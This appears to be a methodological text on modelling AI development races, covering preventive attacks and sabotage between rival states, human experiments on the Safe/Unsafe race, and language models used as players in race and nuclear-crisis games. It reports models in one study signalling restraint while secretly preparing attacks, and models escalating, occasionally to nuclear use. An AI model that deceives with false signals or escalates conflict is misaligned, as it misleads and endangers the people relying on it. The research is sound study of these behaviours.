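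That result assumes the follower can see how fast the leader is going. Suppose instead that a fast project looks like a slow one unless the follower discovers it in time, which happens with probability *d*. If the follower attacks only when it discovers a fast project, going fast gives the leader 10 − 11*d* on average. This is more than the 6 it gets from going slowly if *d* is below about 0.36. Going fast is also better for the leader if the follower always attacks, since the leader then gets −1 instead of −2.6.

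So when *d* is below 0.36, the leader goes fast whatever the follower plans to do. The follower can work this out, so it attacks even if it has discovered nothing. The leader ends up with −1 and the follower with −8, whereas a slow deployment would have given them 6 and −3. At higher values of *d*, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because a follower that expects secret racing will still attack, and a leader that expects an attack gains nothing by going slowly.

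Two common doubts about preventive attacks therefore have opposite effects in this example. *Promoting Stability* questions whether an attack could succeed and whether intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war. If success is unlikely, *q* falls below 0.4 and the follower never attacks. But poor intelligence lowers *d*, which leads to an attack on suspicion if *q* is still 0.6. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, although an unexpected breakthrough could catch it off guard.

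When speed is visible, the example predicts no attacks, but Intelligence Rising's facilitators remember several. The leaders in those games may have underestimated *q*, hidden their research, or had no believable way to slow down by the final turn. Each explanation would require a different change to the model.

The example also leaves out the facilitators' observation that fighting destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave teams a reason to rush their systems out. A failed attack could therefore make the leader's deployment more dangerous for everyone, including the attacker.

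### Sabotage and attack in published race models

Many race models have no hostile moves. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that choose only their speed. In the equilibrium they call pacing, a follower always races to catch up, while the leader may wait for fear of a disaster that would hit both. Roussel and colleagues describe a world in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, partly because the laggard's only alternative to pausing is racing. In a RAND model, the choice is whether to accelerate, and war between great powers is one of the risks of doing so. Nobody in that model decides to start the war, so the leader can't prevent it by making a promise to a potential attacker.

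*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI projects are so vulnerable to sabotage that major powers may soon deter each other from pursuing destabilising ones, a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The worked example with visible speed is a small version of this argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that such a system would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects, which corresponds to high values of *d* and *q*. It adds that states could still build misaligned AI under this arrangement.

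RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a gloomier result. Its first model is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. The order of moves explains only part of the difference. In a one-shot game, neither country can hold sabotage back as a punishment, but later versions with repeated play and pre-emptive strikes are even less stable.

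*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) focuses on the leader's intentions. In its formal game, the follower doesn't know whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. The follower can start a preventive conflict, which harms both sides but always stops the leader. With the numbers used above, the follower should attack if it thinks there is more than a 0.4 chance that the leader would use its advantage to dominate. If attacks can fail, it should attack when that chance multiplied by *q* exceeds 0.4. At *q* = 0.6, the chance must be above two thirds.

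Instead of slowing down, the leader could therefore convince the follower that it would not dominate. Intelligence Rising's facilitators came to see an agreement to protect every state's autonomy as critical if a single AI system becomes dominant. Patell and Guest show why a simple promise may fail. Unless the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination, that leader would make the promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it.

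*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares deploying advanced AI with launching a nuclear first strike, where a state has to count the damage it would suffer from retaliation if the strike failed. In the worked example, adding a further loss of 20 after a failed attack raises the follower's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a state from deploying advanced AI, since a state that waits will suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. This assumes that a waiting state can't stop its rival, and waiting would be less dangerous if it could attack.

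A desperate follower might also gamble on its own research. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models contests in which competitors can make steady progress or take a risky move. It finds that followers gamble to catch up, while leaders sometimes gamble to pre-empt them. If a losing team rushed an untested system into use during the game, the modeller may need to add a risky research move more than a new weapon.

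### Keeping anecdotes from taking over the model

Each type of move added to the model multiplies the number of ways a race can go. In nine rounds of the Safe/Unsafe race, two companies with two choices each can produce about 262,000 sequences of moves. If both can also steal and attack, the number rises to about 69 billion. A computer may still be able to handle this many, but people will struggle to explain the results. A model with enough special moves can also reproduce almost any session, including the accidents that made it memorable.

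Modellers can limit this by developing the new structure from some sessions and setting others aside to test it. If a theft move helps to explain only the session that inspired it, it may belong in a footnote rather than in the model. Whenever modellers add a move, they should also try removing older ones, because a new move sometimes makes an old one unnecessary.

Players may explain a move differently once they know its result. A team may say that a failed attack was only meant to send a signal, or describe a panicked guess as a plan after it succeeds. Coders should rely on what each team wrote before the ruling and record later explanations in a separate column. If the earlier notes don't show a move's purpose, coders should record the purpose as "unclear".

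Analysts are also likely to find the moves they expected. Someone who has just built a model that includes theft may code every cyber operation as theft, even one meant to destroy a system. To guard against this, two people should code the log independently, at least one of them without knowing the model or its predictions. The coding scheme also needs an "other" category with room for a description, and if many moves end up there, the scheme is too narrow.

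Raw agreement between the coders can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Suppose they sort 40 moves into "research" and "hostile" and agree on 32, or 80%. If each uses "research" for 70% of the moves, they would agree on 58% by chance alone (0.7² + 0.3²). Their agreement is therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect ((0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52). They should discuss the eight disagreements but keep their original codes, because a dispute over whether an operation was theft or sabotage may show that the players had both in mind.

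Finally, the team should write down its rule for adding moves to the model before anyone plays. The rule could require all three tests, list the parameter values to use in the third, and allow no more than two additions per round of the cycle. After an exciting session, people will want to make an exception for a move everyone is talking about. They can instead list it as a candidate and see whether it comes up again with another facilitator.

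## Estimating model parameters from players' choices

A modeller who adds a move to a race model has to set its parameters, and can estimate some of them from players' choices. In the worked example of a follower's attack, a game could show how often followers attack on mere suspicion, but not how likely an attack is to succeed, because the rules or the adjudicator decide that.

The same limit applies to the chance that careless development ends in disaster. The instructions for the Safe/Unsafe race stated the maximum risk to participants. Their choices can therefore show how people respond to a stated risk, to a rival's last move, and to being ahead or behind. They can't show how likely a real AI disaster is, because participants would have had no reason to choose differently if the chance were one in ten or one in a million.

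### A choice rule that allows for error

An equilibrium model assumes that everyone always picks the best option. A logit choice rule assumes only that people pick better options more often. If Unsafe is worth *D* points more than Safe to a player, the rule gives

P(Unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−λ*D*</sup>)

where λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player flips a coin, and at a very high λ the player almost never errs. The rule also says that the logarithm of the odds of Unsafe (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) equals λ*D*.

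Suppose a company is half a step behind going into what both companies know is the last round. This example leaves out round payoffs and setbacks to keep the arithmetic short. If the rival plays Safe, playing Unsafe turns a defeat into a tie worth 50 points. If the rival plays Unsafe, the company loses either way. A player who believes the rival will play Safe with probability *b* therefore expects to gain 50*b* points from playing Unsafe. If the player also dislikes unsafe development as much as losing *k* points, then *D* = 50*b* − *k*.

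These four invented players differ in beliefs, values or sensitivity. The last three columns show how often each plays Unsafe in the original game and after two changes to the payoffs:

| Player | *b* | *k* | λ | Original game | Prize doubled | 10 points for playing Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 20 | 0.10 | 73% | 98% | 50% |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 0.05 | 73% | 92% | 62% |
| C | 0.4 | 10 | 0.10 | 73% | 95% | 50% |
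| D | 0.3 | 10 | 0.20 | 73% | 98% | 27% |

A modeller could not tell these players apart with any amount of data from the original game. Doubling the prize separates A from B and C but not from D, who is half as confident as A that the rival will play Safe and twice as sensitive to payoffs. A guaranteed payment for playing Safe separates A from D because its effect depends only on λ. With both changes, the modeller could recover all three numbers if the logit rule is right.

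In a real race, however, a bigger prize would tempt the rival too, so *b* would change along with the prize. An experimenter can avoid this by changing one player's payments and telling that player that the rival doesn't know. Alternatively, the experimenter can ask players before they choose what they expect the rival to do, although the question may make them think harder.

A modeller who only wants to predict more play of the same game can ignore all this, but predicting a policy's effect requires knowing which parameter the policy would change. An inspection scheme changes what companies believe about each other, while a fine changes their payoffs. Both may do little if a company skips tests because its managers are confused.

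### The Safe/Unsafe race with paid participants

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a test of the rules. Each participant raced against a stranger and could see both sides' previous choices and progress. Participants received a fixed fee of £2, and the prize of 100 points was worth another £2. The instructions described a race for "technological supremacy" and never mentioned AI.

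Before collecting any data, the researchers had publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they played Unsafe. To measure that attitude, they had each participant choose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

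The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. The published effect sizes imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 5 percentage points less Unsafe play at 90% risk to about 7 points more. These results make a large response to this change in risk unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

That result counts against computing players' behaviour instead of measuring it. If players can use only the four plans introduced earlier (always Safe, always Unsafe, and the two that copy the rival after a fixed opening), equilibrium play is Unsafe in every round at 60% and Safe in every round at 90%, but the participants' share of Unsafe choices barely changed.

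When people did not behave as the original model predicted, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time, a significant difference from each of the other groups in simple tests. But the new group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% risk group and 43% of the 90% risk group. These differences in play were no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and accounted for paired participants' influence on each other.

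Pairing also affects how precise the estimates are. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, but these come from 338 people in 172 pairs, or about 17 decisions per pair. If any two decisions from the same pair have a correlation of 0.15 (an assumed figure), the sample estimates the overall rate of Unsafe play about as precisely as 860 independent decisions would. The effective sample is even smaller for comparing risk levels, because players in the same pair faced the same risk. The comparison between 60% and 90% risk uses 53 and 70 pairs, respectively.

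### Exploratory results on rivals, position and first moves

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. They label these analyses exploratory, so the results are better treated as hypotheses for a new experiment than as confirmed findings.

The strongest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.607. This is added to the logarithm of the odds, so an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the participant's odds of playing Unsafe by e<sup>0.607</sup>, or about 1.8. This applies when the participant has just played Safe and the gap between the companies is average, which means they are roughly level. If a participant in that state has a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the rival plays Safe (odds of 1 to 1), the chance rises to about 65% after the rival plays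 Unsafe (odds of 1.8 to 1).

The size of the increase depends on the starting chance. Someone who starts at 20% would go to about 31%, a rise of 11 points instead of 15. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.192, so the 65% could plausibly be anything from 56% to 73%.

Another reason this may not be the effect of a rival's move is that someone inclined to play Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same. The rival's move then predicts what that person would have done anyway. In a second analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 57%. To isolate the effect, an experimenter could have people play against a program that chooses its moves at random, and tell them so.

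Even the larger estimate is far below certain copying. A rival loses much less from an Unsafe move that raises the chance of retaliation from 50% to 65% than from one that makes retaliation certain. A modeller who wants to represent these participants should replace the copying rule with a probability.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the study's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. The direction of the relationship depends on what happened in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients in the fullest regression gives these changes in the log-odds of Unsafe for each step a participant is ahead:

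| Participant's last move | Rival played Safe | Rival played Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | +0.17 | +0.21 |

After two Safe moves, people who were behind were more likely to play Unsafe (p = 0.048), but this result is not significant if the regression omits the participant's first move. After people had played Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe. A simpler regression without these interactions also links being ahead to slightly more Unsafe play. This may be because people who often play Unsafe get ahead by doing so and then keep playing it. A modeller could include a possible catch-up effect, but should check that the model's conclusion holds without it.

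People who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more often later. In the fullest regression, an Unsafe opening multiplied the odds of playing it later by about 1.24, though this was not statistically significant at conventional levels. That regression still leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

### Fitting a population of imitators

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model to explain the results. It contains a population of 100 simulated players, each following one of the four plans. From time to time a player compares its average payoff with another player's and may adopt that player's plan. The probability of switching follows a logit rule:

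P(switch) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(other's payoff − own payoff)</sup>)

Here β is the strength of selection, which measures how much payoffs influence imitation. A player also picks a plan at random with probability μ, called the mutation rate. The researchers calculated how common each plan would be in the long run, and from that how often the population would play Unsafe.

The researchers began with strong selection, β = 2 and μ = 0.02. With these values, the plan that always plays Unsafe dominates at 10% risk, the copier that opens Unsafe dominates at 60%, and the copier that opens Safe dominates at 90%. Human players were much less consistent. The researchers then fixed μ at 0.05 to allow for noisier behaviour, and found that β = 0.01 fitted the data best. The model then reproduced the main pattern, with a small difference between the two higher risks and more Unsafe play at 10%.

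At a selection strength of β = 0.01, payoffs hardly affect which plans players adopt. A player who sees someone else earning 10 points more adopts that person's plan with a probability of 52.5%, whereas at β = 2 the switch is practically certain. If β were zero, the population would play Unsafe half the time, because swapping Safe and Unsafe in the four plans produces the same four plans. Participants played Unsafe between 56% and 64% of the time, so a model with almost no selection comes close to the observed rate without explaining their choices.

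The researchers also chose the copying plans because of patterns in this dataset, then tuned β to the same data. A good fit shows that the four plans can produce behaviour like the participants', but many other explanations could account for that behaviour too. To validate the model externally, researchers would have to fix β and μ in advance and test its predictions with new people or new rules, such as a setback that ruins both companies.

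The 10% group was a partial test of this kind. An updated version of the model had predicted clearer differences at low risk, and the new group did play Unsafe more. But the model had predicted only the direction of the change, and the new group also differed in its dates of play and its players' nationalities, which could also explain the result.

### Why tabletop exercises give wider ranges

A tabletop exercise produces far fewer comparable choices than an online experiment. Reddie (2024) lists several other obstacles to analysing traditional wargames, including unrepresentative players, rulings by the organisers and the influence of sponsors. Organisers often collect data only incidentally, keep it private and treat their designs as intellectual property. Outsiders therefore can't easily combine data from many games into a larger sample.

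Suppose an event, such as an attack on the leader, appeared in 12 of 17 documented games of Intelligence Rising. (The 12 is invented, but facilitators completed forms for 17 games.) The observed rate is 71%, and a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions in small samples, gives a 95% range of about 47% to 87%. This calculation assumes that the games are independent and that a game's events did not affect whether anyone documented it.

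Neither assumption is safe. Facilitators may be more likely to fill in a form after an exciting session. If 20 of the 43 games had an attack, and facilitators documented 12 of those but only 5 of the other 23, the true attack rate would be 47%, at the bottom of the interval.

The games also shared three facilitators. If each ran about a third of the 17 games, and results from the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.2, the sample would provide only as much information as about nine independent games. The interval would widen to about 38–90%. A modeller who needs a precise rate should therefore use the tabletop exercise to identify the event, then measure how often it happens in a simpler game that hundreds of people can play.

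### Wargames with hundreds of groups

In *Next-generation wargames*, a 2018 article in *Science*, Reddie and colleagues proposed using online games to build large datasets that other researchers could replicate. They then developed SIGNAL, a wargame about nuclear conflict in which three players run fictional countries for five rounds. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Players can trade, threaten and attack, and software applies fixed rules, so the game needs no adjudicator.

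The designers built SIGNAL to find out whether smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games. In 209 games, the nuclear countries had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The dataset has 1,275 player records, but players in the same game affect one another and share its conditions, so the number of independent comparisons is much closer to 425.

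Reddie and Goldblum also put similar scenarios to people in a survey. The survey suggested that the additional weapons made escalation more likely, but in the game the effect was weaker and not statistically significant. In both settings, people used low-yield weapons instead of high-yield ones. A parameter can thus depend on whether people answer a question about a crisis or spend an hour dealing with opponents who respond.

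Researchers could study AI races in the same way, for example by randomly giving half of several hundred groups the option of inspecting a rival's research. The difference in outcomes between the two halves would be an estimate of the effect of that option under the game's rules. Because the groups are assigned at random, this estimate would be better than one from comparing tabletop sessions with different scenarios and facilitators.

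Large samples also have drawbacks. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that they had to simplify the game so that people could learn it quickly. Some players still ignored the goals the game set. A few tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, while others provoked their opponents or used nuclear weapons at random. A modeller who fits a logit rule to such data would count the choices of players seeking a tie as errors, even though those players were pursuing something they valued.

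Letchford and colleagues also found in early tests that even a superficial resemblance to real countries changed how people played, so they made their map as unfamiliar as possible. People might also race differently if their rival in a game is "a Chinese AI company" instead of "Player B". Unfamiliar names help an experimenter isolate the effect of a rule, but the resulting estimate may not apply where names affect people's choices.

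Data from such games can help set a model's parameters or test its predictions. *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020) analyses 44 SIGNAL board games and suggests that early conflict tends to keep a game in conflict. A modeller could represent this by giving simulated countries a memory of past attacks, and then test the model on other games.

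### Do online participants choose as officials do?

Nobody has shown that the people who play these games choose as AI executives or government officials would. Lakkaraju and colleagues consider this a question for research, and cite studies in which both experts and non-experts show biases, though not necessarily the same ones. They also argue that an experiment can identify the effect of a change in its rules even if people behave differently in real life. This is true of the effect inside the game, but a modeller who applies the estimate to officials still has to assume that they would respond by a similar amount.

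Reinhardt and Lakkaraju (2019) describe three versions of SIGNAL: a board game for knowledgeable and expert players, an online game for anybody, and a tabletop exercise for elite players. Comparing the results won't isolate the effect of expertise, because the format changes along with the players. For example, the board game takes about four hours face to face, and the online game takes one. The country without nuclear weapons won far more often than its rivals in the board game, but the three countries did about equally well online. Letchford and colleagues could not tell whether people approached the two formats differently or the board-game sample was too small.

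A better test would give officials the same task as everyone else, but it would be hard to find enough of them. In the Safe/Unsafe experiment, the share of Unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points between participants, judging by the published effect sizes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between officials and ordinary participants, a study would need about 90 people in each group, and more after allowing for pairing. If a dozen officials played at 60% risk, researchers comparing them with the 105 participants already in the data could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more.

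Even officials who played the online race would decide alone, within two minutes, for a £2 prize. A real decision to skip a safety test may involve lawyers, engineers and a board, and take weeks. It's hard to say how these differences would affect the result. Colleagues might talk an executive out of a reckless choice, or they might persuade one another that the rival is about to win and so skip the test.

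### Reporting an estimate

A single number copied from a game into a model soon loses its history, and later readers may take it for a fact about AI companies. Anyone reporting an estimate should therefore state:

- who made the choices, and what they stood to gain or lose
- the rules of the game and the situation to which the number applies
- how many independent groups played, as well as how many decisions they made
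- the range of values that the data allow, including results from other reasonable analyses
- whether the researchers planned the analysis before seeing the data.

A report on how players respond to a rival in the Safe/Unsafe race might read: "A total of 172 pairs of online participants raced for a £2 prize and bore their own setback risk. In an exploratory analysis of participants who had just played Safe and were roughly level with their rival, an Unsafe move by the rival was associated with a rise in the participant's chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to between 50% and 73%." The range combines the 95% intervals from the two analyses described earlier.

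A modeller studying AI companies could start with that range but should also test the case where companies always copy a rival that cuts corners, because nobody has measured how closely real companies follow such a rival.

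## Using language models as players

Researchers can work around the shortage of human players by using a language-model player, which is a language model prompted to choose moves for an actor in a game. It can play hundreds of races overnight. Unlike a person, it can also start from the same position repeatedly without remembering its earlier attempts.

Researchers use language models as players either to stand in for people or to study how AI systems decide. A model that stands in for people has to choose as they would, including making their mistakes. Researchers who expect companies or governments to hand decisions to AI systems don't need the model to resemble people, but they do need to test the system those organizations would use, with realistic instructions. Readers easily confuse the two purposes. A language model's decision to launch missiles in a game is weak evidence of what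 a president would do.

### Setting up the game

1. Write down each player's role and what it may know.
2. Decide whether players choose moves from a list or write their own.
3. Collect all simultaneous moves before revealing any of them.
4. Let software update the state of the game.
5. Record the exact model version and settings, and keep them fixed.
6. Run the game many times.
7. Save every prompt, reply, move and change of state.

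Telling a language model to play a "bold" executive can determine much of a game's outcome. Pham and colleagues gave language models in the Safe/Unsafe race one of six personas, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

If players should have different information, they also need separate records of the game. In Snow Globe, the program by Hogan and Brennen, each player can have its own, possibly incomplete, history. Players there write their moves freely, but a fixed list of moves makes runs easier to count and compare.

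Keeping moves hidden requires a separate request to the model for each player. If one conversation produces both companies' moves, the first company's move is already in the model's context when it generates the second's. Pham and colleagues' software sends every player the same position and waits for all the replies before calculating progress, payoffs and setbacks.

Sometimes a model's reply contains no valid move, and the software has to substitute one. The substitute changes the position in every later round, so Pham and colleagues treat the whole race as contaminated. Because moves affect later rounds, they also count races rather than single decisions as their main independent observations.

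### Checking whether the player follows the race

A model can reply "Safe" or "Unsafe" in every round without understanding the game. To check for this, Pham and colleagues wrote 41 test questions about the race and collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model.

| What the question tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up one round's payoff | 100% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
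| Scoring a finished race | 53.3% |
| Working out the position from past moves | 37.0% |
| Updating the position after a round | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

This model would have passed an organiser's quiz on the rules, but it usually couldn't work out how a round had changed the position or what a choice was worth on average. Arithmetic was part of the problem, as the model's overall accuracy was 76% when the researchers showed it a verified calculation and 52% when they didn't.

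These scores apply only to Qwen2.5-7B. Pham and colleagues later compared people with seven newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but they don't report the same audit for those models. The newer models may answer the audit's questions correctly, but Qwen's scores are a reason to test them with the same questions.

### Changing the words but not the game

Reversing the order of the possible answers never changed Qwen's answer in the seven pairs of questions that tested this. Rewording changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but changed whether the answer was correct in only three.

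Pham and colleagues also tested whether presentation changed how models played. In 30 races, the player saw a card showing what each combination of moves would do to its payoff, progress and risk in the current round. In 30 matching races, it had to work this out from the rules. Players chose Unsafe 61% of the time with the card and 52% without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true difference could be small. Only 3% of first-round choices differed between matching races. Most of the gap appeared later, once earlier choices had led to different positions.

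The researchers replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, then presented the same race to Qwen through eight different stories, keeping the rules and payoffs identical. Qwen's play in six of the stories differed from its play in a plain, abstract version by as much as 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but no story made a difference when Q meant Safe.

The researchers alternated the letters' meanings between repetitions instead of trying both in each, so the effect of the letters may be mixed up with differences between repetitions. The results therefore don't show that Qwen favours one letter. Qwen also failed the accompanying comprehension test, with only 12.5% of its updates to the position correct, and a model that doesn't follow the game may be reacting to almost anything in the prompt. In these races too, paired first-round choices agreed across the stories,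 so an organiser who tested only opening moves would have found nothing wrong.

### Seven models and 340 people

Pham and colleagues compared the first five rounds of 420 language-model histories, 60 from each model, with those of 340 participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. A history is one player's sequence of moves and positions, along with the rival's moves. A clustering program, which groups similar histories without predefined categories, found 11 common patterns.

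| Player | Unsafe choices | How its histories compare |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 95% fall into three mostly safe patterns |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 93% fall into two patterns, both with a Safe opening |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | All fall into two patterns, both with a Safe opening |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% fit none of the common patterns |
| People | 56% | All 11 patterns occur |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | Almost none resemble people who start cautiously |

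An average doesn't show what a player responds to, so GPT-5.4-nano may be a poor substitute for people even though its averages are close to theirs. Imagine three populations that each play Unsafe half the time. In the first, everyone tosses a coin. In the second, everyone copies their rival's last move. In the third, half the players always play Safe and the other half always play Unsafe. Suppose an inspection scheme makes one company in each race play Safe throughout. A rival who copies will play Safe from the second round on, but rivals in the other two populations will play as before. A modeller who knew only the average could not predict whether the scheme would work.

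Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict the next moves of human participants and of GPT-5.4-nano from five facts, such as the risk level and who was ahead. The rival's last move supplied 48% of the program's predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. These percentages are tentative because the program predicted both populations poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 for people and 0.56 for the model.

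The resemblance also disappeared in the three-company race, where GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 84% of the time. That race used a different payoff formula and a longer prompt, so the extra rival may not have caused the increase, and no people played that version. Still, a modeller who had accepted GPT-5.4-nano because of its 54% rate would have had no reason to expect the increase.

GPT-5.4-nano, however, came closest to people's variety by another measure. The researchers sorted the human participants into four types, and GPT-5.4-nano was the only one of the seven models with histories in all four. About half of its histories resembled those of cautious starters, compared with 39% of people's.

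The experiment's design may explain part of the other models' narrowness. Each model raced against copies of itself, while each person raced against a stranger. People who played against exact copies of themselves would probably produce fewer patterns too. An experimenter could test this by having models from different developers race each other, or by giving every player the same set of recorded human opponents.

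Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. People's choices changed far less, so Opus is a poor substitute for these participants. The result is still useful to a researcher studying AI systems, who would want to know whether Opus remains so sensitive to risk when nobody states the risk as a number, since a real company wouldn't be told the number.

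When both players are the same model, an analyst can also mistake similar play for retaliation. The rival's last move predicted Opus's next move well, but the rival was another copy of Opus reacting to the same stated risk, so their moves would have matched even if neither had responded to the other.

### Language models in crisis games

Researchers had already put language models into crisis games with more varied moves than Safe and Unsafe. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model at a time play all eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 listed actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Software adjusted quantities such as military capacity, and a separate language model described the consequences.

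All five models in the study escalated to some degree, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Arms races were common, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. No people played the game, so the study can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also several generations old.

GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model whose developer had not trained it on human feedback, which means having people rate a model's answers and training it to favour the ones they prefer. In a policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the same team says this result underscores the importance of such training. That is plausible, but one model is weak evidence, especially since GPT-4-Base was also worse at following instructions in general and had less information, because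 the full record of past actions didn't fit in its prompt.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried to make it escalate less. They lowered its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and added short instructions to the prompt. The table gives each version's average escalation score over ten runs. The score rises with each hostile action.

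| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Told to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Elbaum and Panter go too far in concluding that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can control escalation with little effort. They tested one model in one scenario, and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less still achieved their goals. Nuclear use fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but the rate in the original version amounts to only about six nuclear actions across all ten runs.

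Race modellers have reason to be cautious about these escalation scores. If fewer than 50 added words can more than halve the score, then it reflects the prompt at least as much as it reflects conflict. Lowering the temperature also narrowed the range of scores across runs, from about 1–12 to about 1–5. The narrower range is useful if the user wants a predictable adviser, but it makes the model a worse stand-in for a varied group of people.

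Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose both a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the software replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

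The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to attack. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. A race modeller could also record signals separately from actions, so that cheating is recorded directly. For example, in a game about a treaty, a company could announce a pause and keep training in the same turn, and the log would show both.

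Deadlines seemed to change the results greatly. Claude won every open-ended game against another model but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. But the samples were small. Payne's totals imply that GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games, three of them against Claude, and won six of its eight games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, such as a contest over resources, which may explain some of the change. Even so, anyone using language models in a race game should try it both with and without a known end.

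Payne's players also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. This reasoning may not explain the moves, because a model can generate a sensible reason that had little influence on its choice. An experimenter can test a stated reason by changing the cited fact. If a model's stated reason for escalating is that its rival had broken a promise, the experimenter can replay the same position with the promise kept and see whether the model still escalates.

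### Comparing models with people in a crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same simulated crisis. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams advising an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same roles in separate games. Players chose among 21 actions over two moves.

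GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, where a match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the action was chosen. Noisy data can hide a real difference, and a count of matches doesn't show how the models differed from the experts on the remaining actions. All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically. A modeller interested in first strikes and one interested in automation would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether those two models were more careful than the experts.

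Lamparth and colleagues had each model write the discussion among a whole team of players, and found these conversations shallow and farcically harmonious. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Personas had larger effects in two other studies, possibly because the instructions were different. Pham and colleagues described how willing an executive was to take risks, which changed play enormously. Snow Globe gave its aggressive leaders permission to start a war, and more aggressive leaders produced more wars. Lamparth and colleagues instead described the members of a team, whose differences may have vanished in the agreeable conversation that followed. An organiser therefore can't assume that a persona will change play, or that any change will be realistic.

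A more recent paper, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compares six models with groups of students on American MBA programmes in four simulations, covering the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, but agreement fell to between 16% and 33% in the second.

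Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. The second-round agreement is therefore about as good as guessing. The first-round agreement is better, at least for the leading models, but it is hard to judge without knowing how often two groups of students would agree. The number of decisions suggests there was only about one student group per actor.

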